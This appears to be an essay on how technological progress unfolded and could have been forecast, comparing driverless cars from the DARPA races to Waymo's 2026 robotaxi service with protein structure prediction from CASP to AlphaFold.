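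But the finishers also had to drive the hard part of the course, Beer Bottle Pass. There, the bank on Stanley's left reached well into the corridor DARPA had marked out, and the car drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre. Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving 66 centimetres further left would have been fatal in many places, so a vehicle that only followed the GPS points would probably not have got through.

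Stanley's tests on the 2004 course provide the most direct comparison because the route was the same. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of it. In December a new team's first complete prototype covered 8.5. By July 2005 the same car could drive all 142 miles, though someone on board had to intervene several times. An easier route cannot explain that improvement, which came three months before the public saw a vehicle finish.

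## From the 2005 race to driverless taxis

The desert races tested vehicles on an empty course. In April 2006, six months after five vehicles finished the second race, DARPA announced the Urban Challenge, in which driverless vehicles would share streets with each other and with human drivers. Six vehicles finished it in November 2007. Thirteen more years passed before the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel.

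### The Urban Challenge

DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge took place on a closed air force base in Victorville, California. Each vehicle had six hours to drive about 60 miles of streets under California traffic rules, which meant merging, parking in marked spaces and waiting its turn at intersections. DARPA also put about three dozen cars with human drivers on the course. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) report in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that 89 teams registered, 53 earned a demonstration through their technical papers, 36 went on to a qualifying event and 11 started the final.

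DARPA's programme manager, Norman Whitaker, told a reporter that morning that anyone who claimed to know what would happen was lying. In Koshzow's account of the day, Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon and General Motors, would not start because a giant television screen next to it was jamming its GPS. It set off nearly half an hour late, after the organisers switched the screen off. The truck TerraMax drove over a concrete island and hit a building. MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided, but both carried on. Six vehicles were still running by early afternoon, and all six finished. Boss won, ahead of Stanford's Junior.

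Six of the 11 vehicles in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge finished the 60-mile course, the first time the contest was held. If all 11 were equally reliable, that implies about 100 miles between failures, counting only failures that ended a run. On a public road, the collision between two of the vehicles, Talos and Skynet, would also have counted as a failure.

Boss planned its driving at three levels. The top level calculated the cost of every route to the next checkpoint, allowing for blocked roads, speed limits and the time a U-turn takes. The middle level decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at an intersection. The lowest level generated a smooth and a sharp path to each of several points a fixed distance ahead, some in the middle of the lane and some to either side. It scored the paths on smoothness, clearance from obstacles and distance from the lane's centre, and the car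 followed the best one.

Intersections made perception harder than it had been in the desert. American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It* (2011) describes how Talos, in testing, stopped for a car that had the right of way, then briefly lost track of it because of sensor noise. When the car reappeared, the software classified it as a new arrival, which put Talos first in the order, so Talos drove forward and the two cars nearly collided. Boss carried radar and laser sensors on two swivelling mounts above its front doors to scan crossing roads.

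Both Boss and Junior also had a spinning scanner with 64 lasers, which Junior used as its main sensor. John Nagle had wrongly thought the desert would require this kind of sensor. Stanley only had to sense the road ahead there, but a car in traffic has to watch every direction.

*Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009) credits part of Boss's success to its handling of abnormal situations and its own glitches. Similarly, if other vehicles blocked an intersection for too long, Junior relaxed its driving rules step by step until its planner found a way around.

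The contest left out much of ordinary driving. It had no pedestrians, took place in daylight and dry weather, and lasted one day. Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built Stanley and Junior, wrote in *Toward Robotic Cars* that both DARPA contests were far simpler than everyday driving, and that neither had tested how a car copes with new roads, moved lanes or construction zones. He judged the vehicles "still far too unreliable for practical use".

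### From test cars to paid rides

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. Thrun led it, and the engineers included Chris Urmson, Boss's technical director. Google's founders set the team two challenges, according to a 2013 New Yorker article by Burkhard Bilger quoted in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*. The first was to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, which the team did in less than a year. The second, which took a year and a half, was to complete ten 100-mile routes around the San Francisco Bay Area. A route did not count if the person in the driver's seat touched the wheel or brakes.

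The ten routes looked much harder than the desert race, but as in the race, a car had to complete each one only once. A car that averages 100 miles between interventions completes a 100-mile route 37% of the time, so a team that can retry needs about three attempts per route on average. Completing the routes showed that the car could handle narrow streets, bridges and city traffic, but not that it could do so for 10,000 miles without an intervention.

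Thrun told Bilger that the car could drive itself about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake, and that this was not good enough: "You would never accept it." The car also had trouble in the rain, when its lasers bounced off shiny surfaces.

In October 2015, Google gave a blind man in Austin, Texas, its first ride on public roads without a safety driver. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In December 2018, Waymo began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, though most of the cars still had a safety driver. It opened rides with no one at the wheel to the general public there in October 2020. By early 2023, its cars had covered their first million driverless miles, with or without riders, and had been in two collisions of the kind that human drivers would typically report to the police (Waymo, 2023). Ridership grew from 10,000 rides a week in May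 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

### The service in late 2026

Filings with California's utilities regulator show 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, about 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and its fleet in November was 4,488 vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This is a real transport service, but a small one. All the driverless miles Waymo had reported by the middle of 2026 add up to less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year.

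Waymo's safety record is strong where there is enough data to judge it. The company reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. It counts 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles. This 82% reduction is more certain because it is based on about 180 crashes.

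Waymo's own researchers did most of this work, which is a reason for caution. But the crash counts come from reports that US regulators require, anyone can download the data, and the methods have passed peer review. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, summarised by eWeek, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, so the result has held up as the mileage grew almost fivefold. The choice of comparison matters because the human rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Even at the Phoenix rate, human drivers would have had about 27 serious crashes over the same distance.

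The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get little snow. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are too rare to compare yet. US drivers average about one death per 80 million miles (roughly 40,000 deaths in 3.2 trillion miles a year), so at that rate 271 million miles would include only three or four.

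The service ran into trouble on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. It stopped in May 2026 over problems with construction zones, told federal regulators of more than a dozen incursions into closed work areas, and resumed at the end of July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred the company from its freeways on 11 November, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets and recalled its whole fleet for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped at police hand signals. The US road safety regulator had also opened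 a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

Thrun listed construction zones among the things the DARPA contests had not tested. The incident with three cars also fits a worry that American Scientist raised in 2011, that a design flaw could send one car after another along "exactly the same trajectory off a cliff". This could happen because every car in a fleet runs similar software, whereas human drivers make mistakes more or less independently.

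### Hundreds of miles and millions of miles

A vehicle that averages 200 miles between failures has about even odds of finishing a 132-mile race. Human drivers in Waymo's cities average about 4.8 million miles between crashes with a serious injury. That is about 24,000 times as far, or 4.4 tenfold improvements. The table places other figures on the same scale.

| Event | Average miles between events | Tenfold steps above 200 miles |
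|---|---|---|
| Waymo car gets remote help (California, third quarter of 2026) | 206 | 0 |
| Google car makes a major freeway mistake (Thrun's 2013 estimate) | 50,000 | 2.4 |
| Waymo car has any collision, however minor (California, third quarter of 2026) | 166,000 | 2.9 |
| Human driver in an injury crash | 265,000 | 3.1 |
| Waymo car in an injury crash | 1.5 million | 3.9 |
| Human driver in a serious-injury crash | 4.8 million | 4.4 |
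| Waymo car in a serious-injury crash | about 90 million | 5.7 |

These events differ in kind, so the steps between them do not all represent the same sort of progress. A failure in the desert usually meant that a vehicle got stuck, which seldom hurt anyone. A car that gets stuck every few hundred miles could still have few serious crashes. The count of 4.4 therefore overstates how far the 2005 vehicles were from human safety, though the race results cannot show by how much.

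The first row is the most surprising. A Waymo car gets help from the company's remote staff about once every 200 miles. If each of those requests had ended the drive, the car would have roughly even odds of covering 132 miles, about the same as a strong entrant in 2005. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because city streets are much harder than a desert track and a car that asks for advice has not necessarily failed. Still, it suggests that much of the progress since the races came from making dangerous failures extremely rare and having people deal with the harmless ones, a kind of help that DARPA's rules did not allow.

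Testing becomes harder as reliability improves. *Motion Planning in Urban Environments* (Ferguson, Howard and Likhachev, 2008) puts Boss's total autonomous driving at over 3,000 kilometres, or about 1,900 miles, which was ample for a 60-mile contest. (Koshzow mentions tens of thousands of miles, which may include driving by people.) To be 95% confident of matching human drivers on serious crashes, a company needs about 14 million miles without one. Waymo's first million driverless miles were too few to show this, because human drivers would have had only 0.2 serious crashes in that distance. The company passed 14 million miles between its peer-reviewed papers on 7.1 million miles, published in 2024, and on 56.7 million, published in 2025.

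Getting from 200 miles to 4.8 million takes about 14.5 doublings. Between the two desert races the field doubled its distance every four months, and at that pace cars would have matched human drivers in the summer of 2010. Progress then slowed to about one doubling a year, from 200 miles in 2005 to Thrun's 50,000 in 2013. A forecaster who projected the slower pace forward from 2013 would have arrived at about 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. Some of that agreement is luck, because the calculation mixes freeway mistakes with injuries in cities. The slower pace was still a much better guide than the earlier one, and Thrun's figure was public.

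### Law, liability and cost

Arizona's experience suggests that the cars were not ready long before 2020, contrary to the common argument that law, liability and cost held them back. The state's governor issued an order in support of driverless testing in 2015, so the law was a small obstacle there, but Waymo still took five years to offer the public rides without a safety driver. *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* describes the period in between, when residents of Chandler, Arizona, complained about vans that hesitated too long at a left turn across oncoming traffic, and operation without a safety driver was still very rare and confined to a few streets. Waymo would have had little reason to make its cars hesitate if it had trusted them and worried only about legal trouble.

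The freeway ban supports the same conclusion. California imposed it after the cars had repeatedly entered work zones, and Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the ban did not apply.

Liability probably had a less direct effect. American Scientist cited a RAND Corporation analysis that found the legal problem surmountable, but also argued that the public holds machines to a higher standard than people. If driverless cars have to be ten times safer than human drivers, that adds 3.3 doublings, which would take a little over three years at the pace of 2005 to 2013. A stricter standard can therefore explain a few of the 13 years between the Urban Challenge and the opening in Phoenix.

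Since 2020, cost and regulation explain more, especially why the service is still small. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego only in August 2026. In the third quarter of that year, 47.9% of the company's miles in the state had no rider aboard, and remote staff had to cover those miles too. General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 because of the cost of expanding it, though Cruise's troubles had begun with a driving failure in 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Waymo's investors seem to expect the service to become profitable. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company plans to expand its fleet fivefold in 14 months.

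### How the forecasts turned out

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, which used driving as an example of work that computers could not easily take over. Their driver turns left against traffic and has to make sense of oncoming cars, lights, storefronts and a traffic policeman. They wrote that putting the necessary knowledge into software was "at present enormously difficult" except in highly structured situations. They were describing 2004 and gave no date for a change, though people often cite the passage as a failed prediction because Google's cars were driving in traffic within six years. The left turn was also a good example, since John Leonard of MIT still put it near the top of his list of daily challenges in Electronic Design's *No left turn for autonomous vehicles?* (2017).

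By 2026 their example had become one of the things driverless cars do best. In Waymo's data, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The advantage was much smaller in rear-end crashes, 88 against 169. Hand signals from traffic police remain a problem, as the November recall over them shows.

On 16 March 2004, the blog Robotic Nation predicted that robots would be better truck drivers than people in about 15 years. It expected robots to replace truckers in "2020 or so", putting more than a million drivers out of work. Aurora began the first regular driverless freight runs on US highways only in 2025, between Dallas and Houston, and no job losses on that scale have followed. The blog was right that robots would become safer drivers than people, but this happened with taxis rather than trucks, and some years later than predicted.

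Companies were more optimistic after the contests. At the Urban Challenge, a General Motors spokesman, Scott Fosgard, said the company expected driverless technology to be ready for testing by 2015 and in cars it sold by 2018. Google was already testing on public roads by 2009, but in 2018 no carmaker sold a car that could do without a driver. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo took its first public volunteers in Phoenix in 2017, but with safety drivers, so he was right only on a generous reading. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in April 2019 that his company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none in 2020.

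Thrun expected cars to take over first on highways, "by far the easiest environments for robotic driving", and to work as taxis later. Driver-assistance systems did develop in that order, but driverless cars carried paying passengers on city streets for years before they took them onto freeways. Freeway driving requires less understanding of other people's behaviour, but a mistake at 65 mph does more harm, and a car has fewer places to stop and wait for help.

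The forecast that led to the contests also failed. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and Urmson and colleagues describe DARPA's races as a response to it. In 2015 the share was close to zero. The military had thousands of small remote-controlled robots, mainly for bomb disposal, but no regular units equipped with unmanned fighting vehicles. In 2009 the Pentagon had cancelled Future Combat Systems, the Army programme meant to supply many of those vehicles. Remote-controlled vehicles would have counted towards the goal, so the military could have met it without self-driving ones.

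## Protein structure prediction from 1994 to AlphaFold and after

Much of the suddenness in DARPA's desert races came from measuring progress by the number of finishers. The main contest in protein structure prediction gives every entry a graded score, so a team gets credit for a more accurate prediction even if it is still partly wrong. Even so, after more than a decade with hardly any progress, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins rose from around 40 out of 100 in 2016 to 87 in 2020.

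A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to determine because it follows from the gene. Finding the shape requires experiments with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, which can take years. For most proteins the sequence fixes the shape, so a computer ought to be able to work out the shape from the sequence. By 2020 researchers had been trying to do this for about fifty years.

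### How CASP works and what it measures

In the early 1990s several groups thought they were close to solving the problem, but some of them may have "predicted" structures they already knew, according to Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland therefore set up a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures are unpublished and sometimes still unsolved. Teams usually have three weeks to submit up to five models of each protein, and automatic servers have three days. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing which team sent which. In 2020, 97 research groups from 19 countries took part, according to Kryshtafovych,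 Schwede and colleagues (2021) in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

A protein's structure is much easier to predict if somebody has already solved the structure of a related protein, because a team can use that structure as a template and adjust it. The hardest targets are proteins without any detectable template, which CASP puts in a category called free modelling.

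CASP's main score is GDT_TS. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and compares the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and averages the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids and a model places 60 of the atoms within 1 ångström, 100 within 2, 150 within 4 and 190 within 8. The percentages are 30, 50, 75 and 95, so the model scores 62.5.

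Because each cutoff is twice the one before, GDT_TS roughly measures how many times the error has been halved. A model with every atom 3 ångströms out of place scores 50, and one with every atom 1.5 ångströms out scores 75. The rule is approximate because accuracy varies within a real model, and reducing an error that is already below 1 ångström doesn't raise the score. Still, a steady rise in GDT_TS means that the error is halving at a roughly steady rate, which is comparable to the doublings of the distance between failures for the vehicles.

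A random model scores about 20. At around 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above 80 most details are too. Above 90, the remaining differences between the model and the experimental structure are about as large as the errors in the experiments.

### The scores since 1994

Predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random in 1994. In 1996 the best models for hard targets still scored below 20 (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, 2021), and the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". The best overall median, which includes the easy targets, rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002 and stayed near there for years (Guinness World Records, *Highest Score at the CASP competition*).

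The organisers reported other kinds of progress during the plateau. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII* (2007), their account of the 2006 round, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues emphasised that some models improved on the best single template and that automatic servers were catching up with human teams. Some people in the field had begun to wonder whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

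The table shows scores for the hardest targets. The last column gives contact precision, which is how often a team was right in its most confident guesses about which amino acids touch each other.

| Round | GDT_TS on the hardest targets | Kind of figure | Best contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP1 (1994) | essentially random | description | – |
| CASP2 (1996) | below 20 | best models | – |
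| CASP5 to CASP10 (2002–2012) | roughly flat | trend of best models | a little over 20% |
| CASP11 (2014) | little change | trend of best models | 27% |
| CASP12 (2016) | around 40 | median of the best team | 47% |
| CASP13 (2018) | under 60 | median of the best team | 70% |
| CASP14 (2020) | 87 | median of the best team | – |

The three medians come from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020). They use the same measure as the best-known chart of CASP results, which AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) adapted from the AI company DeepMind. Other measures give somewhat different numbers. The 2018 trend for the best model from any team on each protein stays above 60 even for the hardest proteins. Pereira and colleagues say the 2018 winner averaged 70 on very difficult targets, which is hard to square with a median under 60 unless they meant a narrower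 set of proteins.

### Contacts from correlated mutations

The plateau ended because researchers got an old idea to work. Many proteins exist in thousands of variants across species, all descended from a common ancestor, and biologists can line up the variants position by position in a multiple sequence alignment. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the first negative, the protein may no longer fold unless the second changes as well. Two positions that tend to mutate together across the alignment are therefore probably close in space, even if far apart along the chain.

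For years the method failed because of indirect correlations. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C tend to change together, even though they may be far apart. From about 2010, new statistical methods could separate the direct links from the indirect ones by considering all pairs at once.

CASP scores this step separately. The assessors consider only pairs of amino acids at least 24 places apart in the chain, and they score a team's most confident predictions, one for every five amino acids. For a chain of 150 amino acids, that is 30 predicted contacts. At 20% precision, 6 of the 30 are right and 24 are misleading. At 47%, 14 are right, and at 70%, 21 are.

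In 2014 the new methods produced accurate models of only two large proteins without templates. By 2016 most teams had adopted these methods. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018) report in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XII* that half of the 32 hard targets longer than 100 amino acids had a model that scored above 50, which teams had almost never achieved at that length. A model of the protein with the deepest alignment (5,095 sequences) scored 80, while 20 automatic servers averaged 39 on it. In a separate test on 14 hard targets, described in *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12*, Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues (2017) improved an existing folding program's GDT_TS by up to 26% by giving it predicted contacts.

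### AlphaFold in 2018

In 2018 the leading teams used deep neural networks to predict contacts, the pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein. A table of all pairs in a chain can be treated as a square image, with a bright pixel for each contact, so researchers could take networks developed for image recognition and train them on known structures. The best precision rose to 70%, and several groups did about equally well (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

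DeepMind, a newcomer, won with a system called AlphaFold. Its network predicted distances as well as contacts, giving a probability for every distance range for each pair of amino acids. DeepMind turned these probabilities into a function that is low when all pairs sit at likely distances, then adjusted the chain step by step to reduce it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also competed, recounts in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the team had tried more complex folding methods and discovered halfway through the contest that this simple approach was enough. Jinbo Xu's group had independently published a distance method a few weeks before the results, but it kept only the most likely distance from each pair's distribution.

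AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas of this kind and half from engineering, and he expected academic groups to make large gains quickly. Those gains came by 2020, when the automatic servers, none of them DeepMind's, performed about as well as the best 2018 entries.

### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

For the next round, DeepMind built an entirely different system. The first AlphaFold had relied on a summary of the alignment, mainly statistics about pairs of positions, whereas AlphaFold 2 worked on the aligned sequences themselves. It used attention, a technique from language models in which a network calculates how much weight to give each piece of its input. One part of the network passed information back and forth between the sequences and a table of pairs of positions. A provisional estimate of which amino acids were close changed the weight each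 sequence got, and the reweighted sequences improved the estimate. A second part turned the result into atom positions, and the system fed its output back in to refine it. Carlos Outeiral, then a doctoral student, wrote in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* that in the graphs DeepMind showed, first passes often scored 70 to 80 and later ones above 90.

DeepMind trained both parts together, or "end to end", by comparing the finished structure with the real one and adjusting the whole network to reduce the difference. Earlier systems learned to predict distances, which could be inconsistent because they were predicted separately. For example, no three atoms can be 3, 3 and 10 ångströms apart. A later step had to resolve these conflicts, which don't arise when a network outputs positions.

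AlQuraishi and a group around John Ingraham had already each built an end-to-end prediction system by 2018, but both systems used much less evolutionary information than the leading teams did, and neither was competitive. Anyone who judged the approach by its scores in 2018 would have expected little from it.

AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 across all targets. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives a mean of 88.0 for the models that DeepMind ranked first, which is lower than the median because a few poor models pull it down. Counting the best of the five models for each protein domain (a separately folding part of a chain), 58 of 92 domains scored above 90 and five scored below 70. Two of those five structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance, which is often used for flexible proteins, and the other three proteins were parts of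 larger complexes that the teams had no information about. The assessors rated the round's targets the hardest yet, based on their similarity to known structures.

### Sequences, structures and computing

The methods of 2014 to 2018 depended on sequence data that other biologists were producing for their own purposes. Moult and colleagues expected contact prediction to become more useful as genome sequencing added sequences to the alignments, and some researchers attribute most of its progress in the 2010s to growing sequence databases. But that growth explains little of the jump in 2020. The statistical methods of 2016 needed at least several hundred suitable sequences per protein, while DeepMind considered about 30 sufficient for AlphaFold 2, which could therefore handle proteins with few known related proteins.

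The number of known structures grew slowly, from about 140,000 in 2018 to about 170,000 two years later. AlQuraishi warned in 2018 that the rate of new structures was not increasing, so "waiting things out will not help". DeepMind's rivals had the same public data and did much worse with it. The data were still necessary, because the networks learned from structures that laboratories had accumulated over decades with public money.

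Computing power was probably not the obstacle either. Outeiral estimates in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026) that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. This figure excludes the experiments that led to the final design, and AlQuraishi thought DeepMind's ability to try many designs quickly was essential in 2018.

### A jump on a graded scale

Steady increases in a vehicle's mean distance between failures could go unnoticed for years and then produce several finishers at once. That explanation doesn't work for CASP, because steady improvement in protein models between 2002 and 2014 would have raised GDT_TS steadily too.

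Averaging over thousands of atoms and four cutoffs smooths out the jumps in GDT_TS that occur when an atom crosses a cutoff, such as by moving from 2.1 to 1.9 ångströms from its proper place. Plain distances also show the same gap. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median backbone error, leaving out the worst 5% of each chain, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, according to DeepMind's own paper as reposted in HackerNoon's *AI can now predict protein shapes with near perfect accuracy*. Going from 2.8 to 0.96 takes about one and a half halvings, and this gap appeared in a single contest.

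Pass-or-fail thinking did affect the headlines. Most people call the problem "solved" at a score near 90, where predicted structures become as good as experimental ones. AlQuraishi estimated that the 2016 advance was about as large in points as the 2018 one, but it got almost no press coverage.

### What trend lines would have predicted

A backtest from 2016 depends heavily on which years the forecaster counts. A forecaster who gave most weight to the plateau would have predicted about 40 for both 2018 and 2020. AlQuraishi drew a line through the 2012 to 2016 rounds and found that AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was about 1.8 times the line's average gain per round. If AlphaFold gained 20 points, the earlier average was about 11, which gives forecasts of 51 and 62. A forecaster who used only the latest gain, from 2014 to 2016, would have predicted about 60 and 80.

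In 2018 AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, the mean score on the hardest targets would reach about 85 in two more rounds, by 2022. Even progress from roughly 60 in 2018 would have put the mean at about 72 in 2020. Repeating AlphaFold's 20-point gain would have put it at 80 in 2020.

| Forecast | Data up to | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plateau continues | 2016 | 40 | 40 |
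| Average pace of 2012–2016 | 2016 | 51 | 62 |
| The 2016 gain repeats | 2016 | 60 | 80 |
| AlQuraishi's trend | 2018 | – | 72 |
| The 2018 gain repeats | 2018 | – | 80 |
| Actual median | – | under 60 | 87 |

These numbers could easily be off by five points, because AlQuraishi worked with means and the actual scores are medians. Running the same arithmetic backwards puts the 2014 score near that of a random model, which is probably too low.

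Every forecast in the table is too low for 2020, but the better ones aren't absurdly low. AlQuraishi's trend reached the right level two years late. Assuming that the latest record gain would repeat would have given a forecast 7 points too low, about a quarter of a halving by the rough rule. The 2016 forecasts vary much more, and the scores alone gave no good reason to prefer the steepest line over twelve flat years.

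### Did the contact methods already show the acceleration?

The contact scores did give such a reason. Contact precision had been stuck for years. It rose slightly in 2014 and then went from 27% to 47% in one round, and the organisers could explain why. They also showed that the accurate models were mostly those with deep alignments, where contact prediction works best. Anyone at the December 2016 meeting could have concluded that the plateau was over. After the next round, Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hardest targets, wrote in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13* of "2 consecutive huge transformations". On this view AlphaFold 2 was the third in a row. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* likewise describes AlphaFold 2's breakthrough as the culmination of continuous progress that included contact prediction and deep learning.

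This view holds up well for 2018. Yang Zhang's team, which came second, improved almost exactly as much as AlQuraishi's trend line from 2012 to 2016 predicted, while still using contacts rather than distances. AlphaFold's gain was about twice as large. AlQuraishi thought that without DeepMind, the field would probably have combined Xu's distances with Zhang's folding program and achieved some of the same gain a round later.

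AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of the field in 2020, even though the other teams knew how the first AlphaFold worked and had had two years to build on it. The best of them, David Baker's group, overtook AlphaFold's 2018 accuracy. But on the hardest targets the second-best models scored below 60, while AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80. AlQuraishi had extended the trend to 72, a score that only AlphaFold 2 reached. Before 2020, one team had rarely dominated like this. The first AlphaFold had the best model for about a third of the targets, whereas AlphaFold 2 lost to another group on only four.

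The contact methods were a precursor and justified expecting large gains. But nobody could have predicted from them that one team would redesign the system and go from a rough fold to near-experimental detail in a single round. AlphaFold 2 has no separate step that turns contacts or distances into a structure, so even a perfect forecast of contact precision would have helped little in predicting that jump.

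### What specialists expected, and how they reacted

AlQuraishi's 2018 estimate is the clearest forecast on record, but he warned that he saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs, and that people might have left the 2018 meeting a bit too optimistic. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he wrote that he had also expected, but had not published, that scores above 90 for most targets would not come until the late 2020s. His forecast for the overall fold was therefore about two years too late, and his forecast for the details perhaps seven or more. Only the first counts as a proper forecast, but he had little reason to invent the second, since it makes him look worse.

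The CASP organisers made an implicit forecast in 2008 when they added a category for refining models. They assumed that methods based on data could reach only a limited accuracy and that atomic detail would require simulating the physics. In 2020 no refined model came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded in their overview of that round that the assumption looked wrong. Three days after the results, Outeiral wrote, "I may now need to change topics." He had chosen structure prediction for his doctorate because he thought a solution would take several more years of work across many lines of research.

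The assessors knew of the result before anyone else outside DeepMind. At an online meeting in August 2020, more than three months before the announcement, Nick Grishin remarked that the anonymous group 427 was either close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". The group around Andrei Lupas, another assessor, proposed a test that nobody could cheat on. For almost ten years they had been unable to turn their X-ray data on one membrane protein into a structure, because the method needs a good approximate model to start from. With group 427's model, which scored about 80, they solved the structure readily. The next best teams' models scored about 55 and were poor starting points.

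AlQuraishi heard a few days before the meeting that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and assumed a median of about 80. The actual median was 92.4, and he wrote that he had never in his life expected to see such a rapid scientific advance. Moult, who had run every round, said that the problem was solved for single proteins. In *DeepMind and CASP14*, the crystallographer John Helliwell called the result a dramatic advance, but pointed out that function depends on exact atomic positions, that about a third of proteins bind metals, and that predicting where the metal goes was still unsolved.

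### Complexes, RNA, drugs and moving structures

Most proteins work with other molecules, and the 2020 CASP round showed little progress on complexes of several proteins. This time specialists expected the improvement that followed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues gave several reasons to expect more from the next round, including a report that Baker's group had used deep learning to predict complexes directly. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, users found within days that it could predict pairs of proteins if they joined the two sequences with a linker. DeepMind then published a version for complexes. At CASP15 in 2022, the success rate for getting both the fold and the interface right was 90%, up from 31% two years earlier, largely because teams had built DeepMind's version into their own systems (Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*). Even some single proteins remained hard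 to predict, and the best GDT_TS on one large target was only 24.

CASP16, held in 2024, is the latest round with published assessments. For single proteins, teams got the overall fold right on every target, but they did much worse on RNA. No prediction of a natural RNA shape unlike any known one exceeded 0.8 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and human experts still beat the automatic methods. Predictors have far fewer known RNA structures to learn from, and accuracy depended mostly on whether those included a close relative of the target.

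Drug binding is hard to predict for a different reason. A drug molecule has no evolutionary history, so no alignment can reveal which parts of it touch the protein. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, does predict how drugs bind. Outeiral describes a test in which researchers took a protein that binds ATP, a molecule cells use as fuel, and changed every amino acid in the binding pocket to glycine, the smallest one, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put the ATP in the pocket, even when bulky amino acids filled the pocket instead and left no room for it. The models seem to have memorized where ATP usually goes in such proteins without learning what makes it bind there.

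Many proteins also switch between shapes, but CASP usually compares a model with only one of them. DeepMind faced this problem in 2020 with a transporter that opens alternately to the inside and the outside of a cell. AlphaFold 2's five initial models of the protein were nearly identical. To get the other shape, the team had to remove the sequence alignment, supply templates of that shape, and then add back only 30 sequences.

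### Has progress slowed since AlphaFold 2?

Isomorphic Labs alone has raised more than $2.5 billion, but Outeiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, thinks the later systems are only marginal improvements. He argues that they still draw on the same evolutionary correlations, and that little more can be gained from them. He also expects companies to publish less. Isomorphic has disclosed little about how its newest system, IsoDDE, works. If rivals can no longer copy the leader, they may not catch up as fast as they did between 2018 and 2020.

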